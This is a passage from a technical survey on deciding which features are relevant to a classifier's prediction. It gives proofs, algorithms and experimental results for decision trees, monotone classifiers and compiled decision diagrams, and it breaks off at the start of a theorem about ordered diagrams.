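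*Theorem.* A feature t is relevant exactly when it occurs in a minimal path set, meaning one that does not strictly contain another path set.

*Proof.* By the lemma, freeing a set of features can change the prediction exactly when that set contains a whole path set. The contrastive explanations are therefore the minimal path sets, and the first section showed that the relevant features are those that occur in a contrastive explanation. ∎

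A minimal path set D also gives a witness set W for each feature t in D, consisting of t and all the features outside D. W is sufficient because a path set that shared no feature with W would lie inside D without t, contradicting the minimality of D. W \ {t} is not sufficient because it shares no feature with D.

For feature 3 in the running example, D is {3, 4} and W is {1, 2, 3}, the witness set from the first section. The only path set containing feature 2 is {1, 2, 4}, and the same construction gives W = {2, 3}. This set does not intersect {1}, so it is not sufficient and does not show whether feature 2 is relevant.

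### Running time and history

Let |X| be the number of features and |T| the number of nodes in the tree. There are at most |T| path sets with at most |X| features each. Comparing every pair takes time proportional to |X||T|², the bound that Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove. This bound relies on each leaf having only one path, so it does not apply to decision diagrams.

Two groups independently found the polynomial algorithm in 2021. In June, Huang and colleagues proved that a tree has at most one contrastive explanation per path, and concluded that relevancy is in P. In August, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, gave the algorithm for trees with binary features and two classes. The June paper's definition already allows real-valued features, since any set of values may label a branch, but Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) describe its result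 as covering only categorical features and present their own theorem as the extension to numerical ones. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, had also treated trees with numerical features and several classes, and derived a single formula that captures all the minimal sufficient explanations of a decision.

The 2025 paper does change the running time. Audemard and colleagues state a bound of (|X| + |T|)|T|, but their proof assumes that the path sets together take up no more space than the tree. This is false for a tree with one long branch. Suppose each of 100 nodes tests a new feature and either stops at a leaf or moves on to the next node. The tree has 201 nodes, but for an input that would stop at every test, the leaves below the first have path sets of sizes 1 to 100, which add up to 5,050 entries. Capdevielle and Cifuentes noticed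 the discrepancy and say they believe the correct bound for the 2021 algorithm is |X||T|².

The faster time is still achievable by walking the tree instead of comparing lists. To test whether a path set D is minimal, the walk starts at the root and enters a branch that v would not take only if the tested feature is in D, so it reaches exactly the leaves whose path sets lie inside D. At each leaf, it counts the different features on which v fails a test along the path. D is minimal if no reached leaf with another class has a count below the size of D. One walk takes time proportional to |T|, and there are at most |T| path sets, so finding all the relevant features takes time proportional to |T|² + |X|.

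### Whole features and single conditions

Audemard and colleagues apply their method to numerical data by treating each condition in the tree, such as "age above 30", as a separate binary feature. This can change which features are relevant.

For example, a tree might grant a loan to anyone over 50, refuse anyone aged 30 or under, and grant it to those in between only if their income is high. An applicant aged 60 with a high income gets the loan. If age is one feature, the path sets are {age} and {age, income}. Only {age} is minimal, so income is irrelevant. If the conditions are separate features, the path sets are {over 50, over 30} and {over 50, high income}. Neither contains the other, so all three conditions are relevant, and the minimal sufficient explanations are {over 50} and {over 30, high income}.

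Each answer is correct for its own question. Fixing age at 60 guarantees the loan at any income, but fixing only the condition "over 30" does not. An auditor who asks whether income is relevant gets opposite answers from the two versions, so it matters which one a tool computes. Huang and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that an algorithm must know which binary conditions come from the same feature and handle them as a group.

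### Asking for several features at once

In the running example, features 3 and 4 are both relevant, but no minimal sufficient explanation contains both. Whether some explanation contains every feature in a given set Y is therefore a separate question from whether each feature is relevant. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that answering it is NP-complete for decision trees. The problem is in NP because one can guess an explanation and check it with a few walks through the tree.

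The hardness proof starts from 3-colouring, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether one can give each vertex of a graph one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Capdevielle and Cifuentes pass through an intermediate problem, but the steps combine into one construction:

1. For each vertex u of the graph, create three colour features u1, u2 and u3, and a fourth feature, the guard of u.
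2. Make a list of pairs. Pair each guard with each of its three colour features, and pair the colour features of the same vertex with each other. For every edge between u and w, also pair u1 with w1, u2 with w2 and u3 with w3.
3. Build a tree that predicts 0 if the two features of some listed pair are 0 and all the others are 1, and predicts 1 for every other input.
4. Take the input in which every feature is 1, and ask whether some minimal sufficient explanation contains all the guards.

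The tree is small because it only has to single out one input for each pair. The contrastive explanations of the all-ones input are exactly the listed pairs, so its minimal sufficient explanations are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every pair.

Suppose the graph has a 3-colouring. Let S contain all the guards and, for each vertex, the two colour features that the colouring does not use. The features outside S stand for the chosen colours of different vertices. Neighbours have different colours, so no two of these features form a pair, and S therefore hits every pair. S is also minimal, because each guard and each unused colour feature forms a pair with the chosen colour feature of its vertex, which is outside S.

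Conversely, suppose a minimal sufficient explanation S contains all the guards. Because S is minimal, dropping the guard of any vertex u leaves some listed pair with no member in the remaining set, so at least one colour feature of u lies outside S. Each vertex u is given the colour of one such feature. This is a 3-colouring, because if two neighbours received the same colour, their colour features would be a listed pair with neither member in S, which is impossible.

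Four vertices that are all joined to each other have no 3-colouring. In the tree for this graph, each of the four guards is relevant, but no minimal sufficient explanation contains all four.

The question is still easy if Y is small. For each feature y in Y, a minimal explanation that contains Y must hit some path set only through y. The algorithm tries every way of assigning such a path set to each y. For each assignment, it removes all the other features in the chosen path sets from F and checks whether the remaining features still hit every path set. If they do, deleting superfluous features gives an explanation that contains Y. In the running example with Y = {3, 4}, the only path set with feature 3 is {3, 4}, and choosing it removes feature 4, so the search fails. The running time grows as |X||T|^(|Y| + 1), which is polynomial for a fixed size of Y but soon becomes impractical on a large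 tree.

### Counting the explanations

A tree can have vastly more minimal sufficient explanations than path sets. Audemard and colleagues consider a complete tree in which every internal node tests a different feature, and the last test on each path leads to class 1 if its feature is 1 and to class 0 otherwise. The input has every feature equal to 1. An explanation that fixes the root feature needs only an explanation for the branch the input takes. One that leaves the root feature free needs an explanation for each branch. If each branch has N explanations, the whole tree therefore has N + N².

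Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The last number belongs to a tree of depth 6 with 63 features and 127 nodes. Only 32 of its leaves have class 0, so the input has at most 32 contrastive explanations. (The 2021 paper claims this growth for every input, but the recurrence requires both branches to give the input the same class, and for some inputs they do not.)

Looking only at the shortest explanations does not help. Audemard and colleagues construct trees in which the number of shortest explanations also grows exponentially, and finding even one is NP-hard. In their 2021 paper, Huang and colleagues instead pass the full list of contrastive explanations to a 1996 algorithm by Fredman and Khachiyan, which produces the minimal hitting sets in time only slightly more than polynomial in the combined length of the input and output lists.

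Counting the explanations that contain a given feature t is #P-complete. The class #P consists of the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and #P-complete problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP. Capdevielle and Cifuentes start from the known #P-completeness of counting a graph's minimal vertex covers, which are the minimal sets of vertices that touch every edge. They add two new vertices t and w with an edge between them. Every minimal cover of the new graph consists of a minimal cover of the old one and either t or w, so the number of covers that contain t equals the number of minimal covers of the old graph. The construction from the previous proof then turns the edges into a tree with t as one of its features.

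Checking whether at least k explanations contain t is feasible for small k. Any new explanation must leave out at least one feature of each explanation already found. The algorithm tries every choice of features to leave out, together with every path set that the new explanation could hit only through t. Analysis of this search gives a running time of about k|X|^k|T|². Capdevielle and Cifuentes instead state k|X|^(k+2)|T|, which does not follow if the tree has more than |X|² nodes.

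Audemard and colleagues use the counts to define the *explanatory importance* of a feature as the share of minimal sufficient explanations that contain it. It is 1 for a necessary feature and 0 for an irrelevant one. In their toy example, a classifier recognises Cattleya orchids by four properties. For a flower with all four, the minimal sufficient explanations are {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, so feature 4 has importance 1 and the others have importance 1/2.

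To compute this share, they translate the path sets into a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond one to one to the explanations. They then convert the formula into a d-DNNF circuit, which allows fast counting but can be exponentially larger than the tree.

### Trees trained on real data

Audemard and colleagues tested these methods on 90 public datasets. They trained ten trees per dataset with CART, a standard learning algorithm, and set no limit on depth. For each tree they explained up to 100 randomly chosen test inputs. The table gives results for six of the datasets. The second column is an average over the ten trees, and the others are medians over the inputs:

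| Dataset | Conditions in the tree | Conditions in one explanation | Necessary conditions | Relevant conditions | Minimal sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 46 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 148 | 14 | 6 | 60 | 10,387 | 54 |
| Spambase | 265 | 15 | 9 | 68 | 15,712 | 50 |
| MNIST, digits 4 and 9 | 268 | 22 | 9 | 91 | 7,392,384 | 61 |
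| Lending loan | 1,131 | 16 | 8 | 226 | about 4.6 × 10^14 | 157 |
| Adult | 2,975 | 16 | 7 | 263 | not available | 201 |

A single explanation includes only a small share of the relevant conditions in these trees. On the Adult data, which concern people's incomes, a typical explanation has 16 conditions, while 263 are relevant. Still, more than nine in ten of the conditions in the tree are irrelevant to a typical decision.

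The path-set algorithm and the search for one explanation ran quickly throughout. Counting the explanations did not finish within 100 seconds per input for 203 of 1,000 inputs on Adult, and for 150 and 336 on two datasets about bank customers. On the other 87 datasets it always finished, with a median time of at most one second. One image of a digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient explanations. PyXAI, a software library for explaining classifiers, can find the necessary and relevant conditions of a tree and count its explanations.

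These numbers refer to conditions, and many conditions can concern the same feature, so they don't show how many of a person's attributes are relevant. Huang and colleagues worked with whole features in their 2021 experiments and limited the trees to depth 6. On 34 datasets, inputs had at most 9 minimal sufficient explanations on average, and the most for any input was 38. Listing all the explanations of an input, including contrastive ones, never took more than a tenth of a second.

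For the Adult data, their tree had 83 nodes, and no input had more than 11 minimal sufficient explanations. The unrestricted trees had about 13,000 nodes on average, and some inputs had more than 10^25 explanations. Tree size and the use of conditions instead of features both contribute to this gap, but the two experiments do not separate their effects. For a tree of depth 6, an auditor can list every explanation and look for the protected feature.

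## Relevance in monotone classifiers

Relevancy is easy to decide for a decision tree because the leaves list every way to change the prediction. A neural network has no such list, and even checking whether one set of features is sufficient for the prediction is coNP-complete in general. If the classifier is *monotone*, meaning that raising the value of a feature never lowers the class, this check takes only two runs of the model, whatever its internal structure. Deciding relevancy for monotone classifiers is still NP-complete, because the number of candidate witness sets can be exponential.

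A lender might want a monotone model so that a higher income never turns a granted loan into a refusal. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) cites methods for training monotone models, including neural networks, random forests, decision trees and support vector machines. If a lower value is better, as with debt, one can reverse the order of that feature's values.

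### Checking sufficiency with two runs

Suppose each feature has a lowest and a highest value, and the classes have an order, such as "refuse" below "grant". For two inputs a and b, a ≤ b means that no feature has a larger value in a than in b. The classifier κ is monotone if a ≤ b implies κ(a) ≤ κ(b). This differs from the monotonicity of sufficient sets, which holds for every classifier.

For an instance (v, c) and a set S of features, the *low input* agrees with v on S and sets every other feature to its lowest value. The *high input* also agrees with v on S but sets every other feature to its highest value.

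*Theorem.* For a monotone classifier, S is sufficient exactly when the low input and the high input have the same class.

*Proof.* Every input x that agrees with v on S lies between the low and the high input, so its class does too. If those two classes are equal, x has the same class, and so does v, so the shared class is c. Conversely, the low and high inputs both agree with v on S, so if S is sufficient, both have class c. ∎

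Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate the check with a classifier for student grades. The final score is the larger of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional research project. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has 10 on the quiz and exam, 5 on homework and no project, which counts as 0. If only the quiz and exam marks are fixed, the low input (all other marks 0) scores 9 and the high input (all other marks 10) scores 10. Both get an A, so {quiz, exam} is sufficient. If only the quiz mark is fixed, the low input scores 3 and gets an E, so {quiz} is not sufficient.

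The theorem fails for classifiers that are not monotone. For example, a classifier might predict 1 when an odd number of its features equal 1. If two features are free and all the others are fixed at 0, the low and high inputs both get class 0, but an input with exactly one free feature at 1 gets class 1.

With this check, the deletion procedure finds one minimal sufficient explanation by running the classifier twice per feature. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds the condition that the classifier must run in polynomial time. For the student above, freeing the quiz mark can lower the grade to C, and freeing the exam mark can lower it to E, so the procedure keeps both and then deletes homework and the project.

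Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the procedure with Anchor, a popular tool that samples inputs to find features that seem to fix the prediction. On a bankruptcy-risk dataset, their procedure ran the classifier 24 times on average, while Anchor ran it 1,217 times. Anchor's explanation was incorrect for 64.1% of the 39 inputs, because another possible input had the same values for the features it named but got a different prediction. On a diabetes dataset, this happened for 18.8% of the 69 inputs.

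### Features that cannot be relevant

If c is the highest class, the high input always has class c, because it is at least as large as v. S is then sufficient exactly when the low input has class c, so checking S takes only one run of the classifier. This gives a simple test for some irrelevant features.

*Lemma.* If c is the highest class and v has the lowest value of feature t, then t is irrelevant. The same holds if c is the lowest class and v has the highest value of t.

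*Proof.* In the first case, the low input has the lowest value of t whether or not t is in S. Removing t from a sufficient set therefore leaves the low input unchanged, so t has no witness set. The second case is the same with the high input. ∎

For example, the project is irrelevant for the student who got an A without one, because a project mark of 0 can't help to guarantee the highest grade. If the same student had scored 10 for the project, the minimal sufficient explanations would be {quiz, exam} and {project}, so the project would be relevant.

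The lemma also explains why feature 2 is irrelevant in the running example. That classifier is monotone because none of its three conditions requires a feature to be 0. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) has the lowest class and the highest value of feature 2.

For a refused loan, a protected feature is irrelevant if the applicant already has the value the model favours. Otherwise, the lemma doesn't apply, and the auditor has to search for a witness set.

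### Proving that relevancy is NP-complete

Checking a witness set W for t takes at most four runs of the classifier, two for W and two for W \ {t}, so relevancy is in NP for every monotone classifier that runs in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard by turning any formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) into a monotone classifier. A CNF formula is an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies it is NP-complete.

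Let Φ be a CNF formula with variables y1, …, yk. The construction has four steps:

1. For each variable yi, create two binary features, x_i for "yi is true" and x_(i+k) for "yi is false". Add one more binary feature, x0, as the target.
2. In each clause, replace yi with x_i and "not yi" with x_(i+k). The result is a formula Φ⁺ without negations.
3. Let the classifier predict 1 if x_i and x_(i+k) are both 1 for some i, or if x0 is 1 and Φ⁺ is true. Otherwise it predicts 0.
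4. Take the input in which every feature is 1, and ask whether feature 0 is relevant.

The classifier has no negations, so it is monotone. It has 2k + 1 features and is about as long as the formula. We call i and i + k a *pair*. A set that contains a pair assigns both true and false to the same variable.

*Theorem.* Feature 0 is relevant for the all-ones input exactly when Φ is satisfiable.

*Proof.* The all-ones input has class 1, the highest class, so S is sufficient exactly when the classifier predicts 1 with the features in S set to 1 and all others set to 0. This happens if S contains a pair, or if S contains feature 0 and at least one feature from every clause of Φ⁺.

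Suppose an assignment satisfies Φ. Let W consist of feature 0 and, for each variable, the feature that represents its value. W contains a feature from every clause, so it is sufficient. It contains no pair, so W \ {0} is not sufficient. W is therefore a witness set for feature 0.

Conversely, suppose feature 0 has a witness set W. Since W \ {0} is not sufficient, W contains no pair, so it must contain a feature from every clause. Set yi to true if i is in W and to false otherwise. Each clause of Φ⁺ has some feature in W. If that feature is i, then yi is true and satisfies the clause. If it is i + k, then i is not in W, so yi is false and satisfies the clause through "not yi". The assignment therefore satisfies Φ. ∎

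Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b), which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. Features 1 and 2 stand for "a is true" and "b is true", and features 3 and 4 for "a is false" and "b is false". The classifier predicts 1 when the following formula holds:

(x1 and x3) or (x2 and x4) or (x0 and (x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4))

The all-ones input has four minimal sufficient explanations:

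| Explanation | What it encodes |
|---|---|
| {1, 3} | a is both true and false |
| {2, 4} | b is both true and false |
| {0, 1, 4} | a is true and b is false |
| {0, 2, 3} | a is false and b is true |

The two explanations that contain feature 0 are the two satisfying assignments, so feature 0 is relevant.

Adding the clauses (a or not b) and (not a or b) makes the formula unsatisfiable. The last part of the classifier becomes x0 and (x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and (x1 or x4) and (x2 or x3). The largest subsets of features 1 to 4 that contain neither the pair {1, 3} nor the pair {2, 4} are {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and each leaves one clause unsatisfied. For example, {1, 4} does not satisfy (x2 or x3). The only explanations are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so feature 0 is irrelevant.

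The construction extends an earlier one by Marques-Silva and colleagues, which has no feature 0. In the earlier construction, the k pairs are always explanations, and another explanation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. They conclude that deciding whether a monotone classifier with N features has more than N/2 explanations for a prediction is NP-complete. Their proof assumes that no literal (a variable or its negation) occurs in every clause, because otherwise a single feature could be sufficient and replace a pair. Huang and colleagues keep this assumption, but feature 0 makes it unnecessary in the proof above.

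### Which monotone classifiers are hard

Relevance is easy to decide for some monotone classifiers. If the classifier is a CNF formula without negations and it predicts 1, we can delete from each clause the features that the input sets to 0. The minimal sufficient explanations are then the minimal sets that hit every shortened clause, and a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in a shortened clause that does not strictly contain another. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove the hitting-set result for CNF formulas with or without negations, and use it in their decision-tree algorithm. Deciding whether some minimal sufficient explanation contains several given features is NP-complete, as it is for trees, even when every clause has only two features.

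A DNF classifier without negations is just as easy. If it predicts 1, its minimal sufficient explanations are the minimal conjunctions that the input satisfies. If it predicts 0, the sets of features at 0 in each conjunction replace the shortened clauses. In the running example, these sets are {1}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. Dropping {1, 4}, which contains {1}, leaves {1} and {3, 4}, the two contrastive explanations from the first section.

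The classifier in the hardness proof is an "or" with a CNF formula inside one of its parts, so it is neither a CNF nor a DNF formula. Multiplying it out into a DNF formula can make it exponentially longer.

Deciding relevance can also be hard for a classifier that uses a single weighted sum. The subset-sum problem asks whether some of the whole numbers a1, …, an add up to exactly B. We can encode it in a classifier that has one binary feature with each of these weights and a feature t with weight 1, and that predicts 1 if the total is at least B + 1. We assume that the numbers add up to at least B, so that the all-ones input has class 1. A witness set for t must reach B + 1 with t but not without it, so its other weights add up to exactly B. Feature t is therefore relevant exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. As with usefulness, this is hard only for large weights.

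For the all-ones input of a two-class monotone classifier with binary features, a feature is relevant exactly when it is useful. Every relevant feature is useful. For the converse, suppose that changing t from 0 to 1 in some input y changes the prediction from 0 to 1. Then t and the features that equal 1 in y form a witness set for t. Both hardness proofs therefore also apply to usefulness.

### Searching by guess and refinement

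Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that decides relevancy for any monotone classifier using only its predictions. A SAT solver proposes sets that contain t, and each failed proposal yields a rule that excludes other sets as well. The rules form a propositional formula with one variable per feature, which is true when the feature is in the set. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Ask the SAT solver for a set P that contains t and obeys all the rules so far. If no such set exists, t is irrelevant.
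2. Run the classifier on the low and high inputs for P. If the classes differ, P is not sufficient, and neither is any subset of P. Add the rule that the set must include at least one feature from outside P, and go back to step 1.
3. If the classes agree, run the classifier on the low and high inputs for P \ {t}. If these classes differ, P is a witness set, and t is relevant.
4. If they agree as well, P \ {t} is sufficient, and so is every set that contains it. No such set can be a witness set for t. Add the rule that the set must leave out at least one feature of P \ {t}, and go back to step 1.

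The rules never exclude a witness set, so a "no" answer is always correct. Each rule excludes at least the set just tried, so the search ends. Each round runs the classifier at most four times. A version for arbitrary classifiers replaces these runs with calls to a solver.

Huang and colleagues trace the algorithm on a classifier that predicts 1 if at least two of x1, x2 and x3 equal 1. A fourth feature has no effect. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and its minimal sufficient explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. With feature 4 as the target, the search can run as follows:

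| Round | P | Class of low input | Class of high input | Rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {4} | 0 | 1 | include 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | {1, 4} | 0 | 1 | include 2 or 3 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 4} | 1 | 1 | leave out 1 or 2 |
| 4 | {1, 3, 4} | 1 | 1 | leave out 1 or 3 |
| 5 | {2, 3, 4} | 1 | 1 | leave out 2 or 3 |
| 6 | {2, 4} | 0 | 1 | include 1 or 3 |
| 7 | {3, 4} | 0 | 1 | include 1 or 2 |

In rounds 3 to 5, also freeing feature 4 leaves both classes at 1. After round 7, the rules require at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 but forbid any two of them together, so the SAT solver finds no further set. Feature 4 is therefore irrelevant.

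The published trace stops after round 5. It records that the low and high inputs for {2, 3, 4} both have class 1, but then adds the rule "include 1", as if the set were not sufficient. That rule contradicts the earlier ones, so the search ends with the right answer but without testing {2, 4} or {3, 4}. The algorithm as Huang and colleagues state it adds the rule "leave out 2 or 3" instead, and the search needs two more rounds.

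With feature 1 as the target, the search can end after two rounds. The first set, {1}, is not sufficient, so the next one must include another feature. If the solver returns {1, 2}, that set is sufficient, but freeing feature 1 gives a low input of class 0. So {1, 2} is a witness set, and feature 1 is relevant.

### How many rounds a "no" takes

The algorithm can confirm that a feature is relevant in the first round if the solver's first candidate is a witness set. Showing that a feature is irrelevant takes at least one round for every minimal sufficient explanation and one for every contrastive explanation.

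Suppose t is irrelevant and let Z be a minimal sufficient explanation. The rules must eventually exclude Z ∪ {t}, which is sufficient. Rules from step 2 exclude only insufficient sets, so the rule that excludes Z ∪ {t} must come from step 4, for some P where P \ {t} is contained in Z. Since P \ {t} is sufficient and Z is minimal, P \ {t} equals Z. Each Z therefore needs its own round. The same argument applies to a contrastive explanation Y, where the set to exclude is all the features outside Y.

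In the example, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both the minimal sufficient explanations and the contrastive explanations, so a "no" answer takes at least six rounds. The trace has seven because the rule from round 1 becomes redundant after round 2. The stretched loan example has at least a million minimal sufficient explanations, so proving that an added, unused feature is irrelevant would take more than a million rounds.

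Huang and colleagues describe a way to get stronger rules. Before adding a rule, the algorithm can enlarge an insufficient P, or shrink a sufficient one, as long as its status doesn't change. In round 1 of the trace, it could enlarge {4} to {1, 4} and add "include 2 or 3" at once. This requires extra classifier runs for each feature, and Huang and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the classifier already took nearly all the time. It can remove redundant rounds but can't reduce the total below the minimum.

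### Results on deep lattice networks

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on deep lattice networks, a type of neural network that can guarantee monotonicity. The first layer rescales each feature, the second consists of lookup tables that interpolate between their entries, and the third is a weighted sum. They trained one network on each of five public datasets. For each network, they picked 200 inputs at random, and for each input a random target feature. The table gives averages per query, except for the last column:

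| Dataset | Relevant | Time | SAT calls | Model calls | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 61% | 8.31 s | 65 | 98 | 40.4 s |
| Breast cancer | 45% | 1.93 s | 20 | 30 | 5.4 s |
| Heart disease | 35% | 6.67 s | 54 | 80 | 31.5 s |
| Nursery | 45% | 1.77 s | 13 | 30 | 4.3 s |
| Pima (diabetes) | 74% | 1.41 s | 13 | 22 | 3.7 s |

Running the network took at least 97% of the time, at roughly 0.06 to 0.08 seconds per call. The SAT solver took at most a few hundredths of a second, even for the query that needed the most calls (291). The model calls include those used to extract a minimal sufficient explanation from the witness set after a "yes". Some averages are below two model calls per SAT call, probably because one network call can evaluate the low and high inputs together.

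These networks have too few features for the experiment to show much about how the search scales. The Pima and nursery datasets have eight features each, so only 128 sets contain a given target, few enough to try them all. The Australian credit data have 14 features and 8,192 such sets, of which the longest search tried fewer than 300. With hundreds of features, the outcome would depend on how many explanations each input has.

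In the few measurements available, the number of explanations is small. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed all the explanations of both kinds for two monotone models, which settles relevancy for every feature at once. Their method uses a SAT solver to propose sets and needs one solver call per explanation plus a final one. A neural network that predicts a car's fuel consumption had 2.35 explanations per input on average, and a tree ensemble for diabetes had 9.09. Running the models took nearly all the time, 105.90 of 105.92 seconds for the neural network.

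### Classifiers that are only partly monotone

A lending model may be monotone in income and debt but not in age or region. Marques-Silva and colleagues require monotonicity in every feature and conjecture that explanations are tractable only under this condition.

Sufficiency can still be checked when a few features break monotonicity. For each combination of values of the free features that do so, one can run the classifier on a low and a high input that differ only in the other free features. The set is sufficient exactly when all these runs give class c. With three free yes/no features that break monotonicity, a check takes 16 runs instead of 2. The number of runs doubles with each further such feature, so the method is practical only when there are few. The refinement algorithm works unchanged with this longer check.

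## Relevance in decision diagrams and compiled circuits

*Knowledge compilation* translates a classifier that is too complicated to query directly into a simpler form that gives the same prediction for every input. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) describes its aim as a compact form that still allows fast operations, such as counting the inputs of class 1 or testing whether two classifiers are equivalent. Darwiche and Ji note that researchers have compiled Bayesian networks (models that link variables by probabilities), neural networks and random forests. A compiled model has the same relevant features as the original because it computes the same function. After compilation, checking sufficiency takes polynomial time, but deciding relevancy remains NP-complete.

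### Four compiled forms

All features in this section are binary. Three of the forms appeared earlier: free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which test no feature twice on a path; ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which also test features in the same order on every path; and d-DNNF circuits.

The fourth form, the sentential decision diagram (SDD), branches on several features at once. Each decision node lists cases that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and attaches a smaller SDD to each case. A tree with the features as its leaves, known as a vtree, determines which features the cases may mention and which belong to the attached parts. If the cases in the running example mention x1 and x2, the top node is:

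| Case | What class 1 still requires |
|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | nothing |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | x4 = 1 |
| x1 = 0 | x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 |

Every SDD is a d-DNNF circuit, because its cases exclude one another and share no features with the parts attached to them. Every FBDD is one too, because a node that tests x stands for "(x and the 1-branch) or (not x and the 0-branch)". An OBDD is an FBDD, and it also amounts to an SDD whose cases each mention a single feature. Darwiche and Ji point out that FBDDs and SDDs are not comparable, because some functions have a small FBDD but no small SDD, and others have a small SDD but no small FBDD.

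### Checking sufficiency in one pass

One method works for all four forms, using the polynomial from the randomised equivalence test described earlier. It checks whether a set S is sufficient by setting the features in S to their values in v and every other feature to 1/2. The polynomial then equals the share of inputs agreeing with v on S that have class 1. S is sufficient exactly when this share is 0 or 1.

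For the running example, the polynomial is x1(x2 + (1 − x2)x4) + (1 − x1)x3x4. Fixing x1 and x3 at 0 gives a value of 0, so {1, 3} is sufficient. Fixing only x1 at 0 gives 1/4, so {1} is not sufficient.

Decision diagrams allow an even simpler check, which *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) uses for FBDDs. The check starts at the root, follows v's edge at features in S and both edges at other features, and tests whether it can reach a leaf of another class. No path tests a feature twice, so each path the check finds is one that at least one input follows.

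The deletion procedure therefore finds one minimal sufficient explanation in polynomial time, and relevancy is in NP. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that finding even one explanation is NP-hard if the classifier can take any form.

### Hardness for free diagrams

The path-set algorithm for decision trees is inefficient on diagrams because exponentially many paths can lead to one leaf. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevancy is NP-hard for FBDDs. They start from a CNF formula Φ, as in the proof for monotone classifiers. That proof gives each literal one feature, but a literal that occurs in several clauses would then need several tests of the same feature on one path, which an FBDD does not allow. The FBDD proof therefore gives each occurrence its own feature.

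1. For every occurrence of a literal in a clause, create a binary feature, its *copy*. The value 1 means that this occurrence counts as true. Add a target feature t.
2. Build a diagram that predicts 1 if every clause has a copy equal to 1. It takes the clauses in turn and tests the copies in each until one equals 1.
3. Build a second diagram that predicts 1 if there is a *conflict*, meaning that a copy of some variable and a copy of its negation both equal 1. It takes the variables in turn.
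4. Let the root test t. Its 1-edge leads to the clause diagram and its 0-edge to the conflict diagram. Take the input in which every feature is 1.

Each copy occurs once in each diagram, and no path enters both diagrams, so the result is an FBDD. It has at most two nodes per literal occurrence, plus the root and the leaves. (Huang and colleagues give each copy the value of its variable, so that a negated occurrence is true at 0. The version here swaps those two values.)

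*Theorem.* Feature t is relevant for the all-ones input exactly when Φ is satisfiable.

*Proof.* Let A be a set of copies. In both diagrams, lowering a copy from 1 to 0 can only lower the class, so it is enough to consider the case where every copy outside A is 0. The set A ∪ {t} is sufficient exactly when A contains a copy from every clause. In that case the clause diagram always predicts 1, so A without t is insufficient exactly when the conflict diagram can predict 0, which means that A contains no conflict. A witness set for t is therefore a choice of copies that covers every clause without a conflict. Making the chosen literals true satisfies Φ, and conversely a satisfying assignment provides a true literal in each clause. ∎

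Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or b). Its copies are a1 and b1 for the first clause, and a2 and b2 for the second, where a2 stands for "not a". The clause diagram tests a1, b1, a2 and b2. The conflict diagram tests only a1 and a2, because b never occurs negated. The all-ones input has four minimal sufficient explanations:

| Explanation | What it encodes |
|---|---|
| {t, a1, b2} | a and b are true |
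| {t, b1, a2} | a is false and b is true |
| {t, b1, b2} | b is true and a can be either |
| {a1, a2} | a is both true and false |

Adding the clause (not b), with copy b3, makes the formula unsatisfiable. Every choice that covers the clauses must include b3, which conflicts with b1 and b2. The other clauses would then need both a1 and a2, which conflict with each other, so t becomes irrelevant.

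Since every FBDD is a d-DNNF circuit, relevancy is NP-complete for d-DNNF circuits as well.

### The ordered case

This proof does not carry over to OBDDs, because the two diagrams test the copies in different orders, the clause diagram clause by clause and the conflict diagram variable by variable.

Using the same order for both diagrams can make them enormous. Suppose Φ has two clauses, one containing y1, …, yk and the other containing their negations, and the order puts the copies from the first clause before those from the second. After the first k tests, the conflict diagram needs a separate node for each combination of values, because any two combinations lead to different predictions for some values of the remaining copies. With k = 30, that is over a billion nodes. Grouping the copies by variable avoids the problem for this formula, but with many clauses the clause diagram may then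 need a separate node for each set of clauses that already have a 1.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes list relevancy for OBDDs as an open problem in 2025, and no later paper seems to settle it. The problem appears to be NP-complete too, by the following argument, which is given in full because it has not been peer reviewed.

The idea is to check one clause at a time and make the clause number part of the input. If a sufficient set leaves the clause number free, it has to deal with every clause.

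The features are t, enough binary digits to number the clauses, and a pair p_j, q_j for each variable y_j. The classifier predicts 0 if p_j and q_j differ in every pair and one of these conditions also holds:

- t = 1, and the clause with the given number is false when each y_j has the value of p_j.
- t = 0, and all digits of the clause number are 0.

Otherwise it predicts 1. A number that belongs to no clause counts as a clause that is never false. In the all-ones input, the features in each pair are equal, so the class is 1.

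An OBDD can test t first, then the digits, then p1, q1, p2, q2 and so on. For each clause, it then needs at most three nodes per variable to compare the pair and evaluate the literal. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives about 121,000 nodes.

*Theorem.* Feature t is relevant for the all-ones input exactly when Φ is satisfiable.

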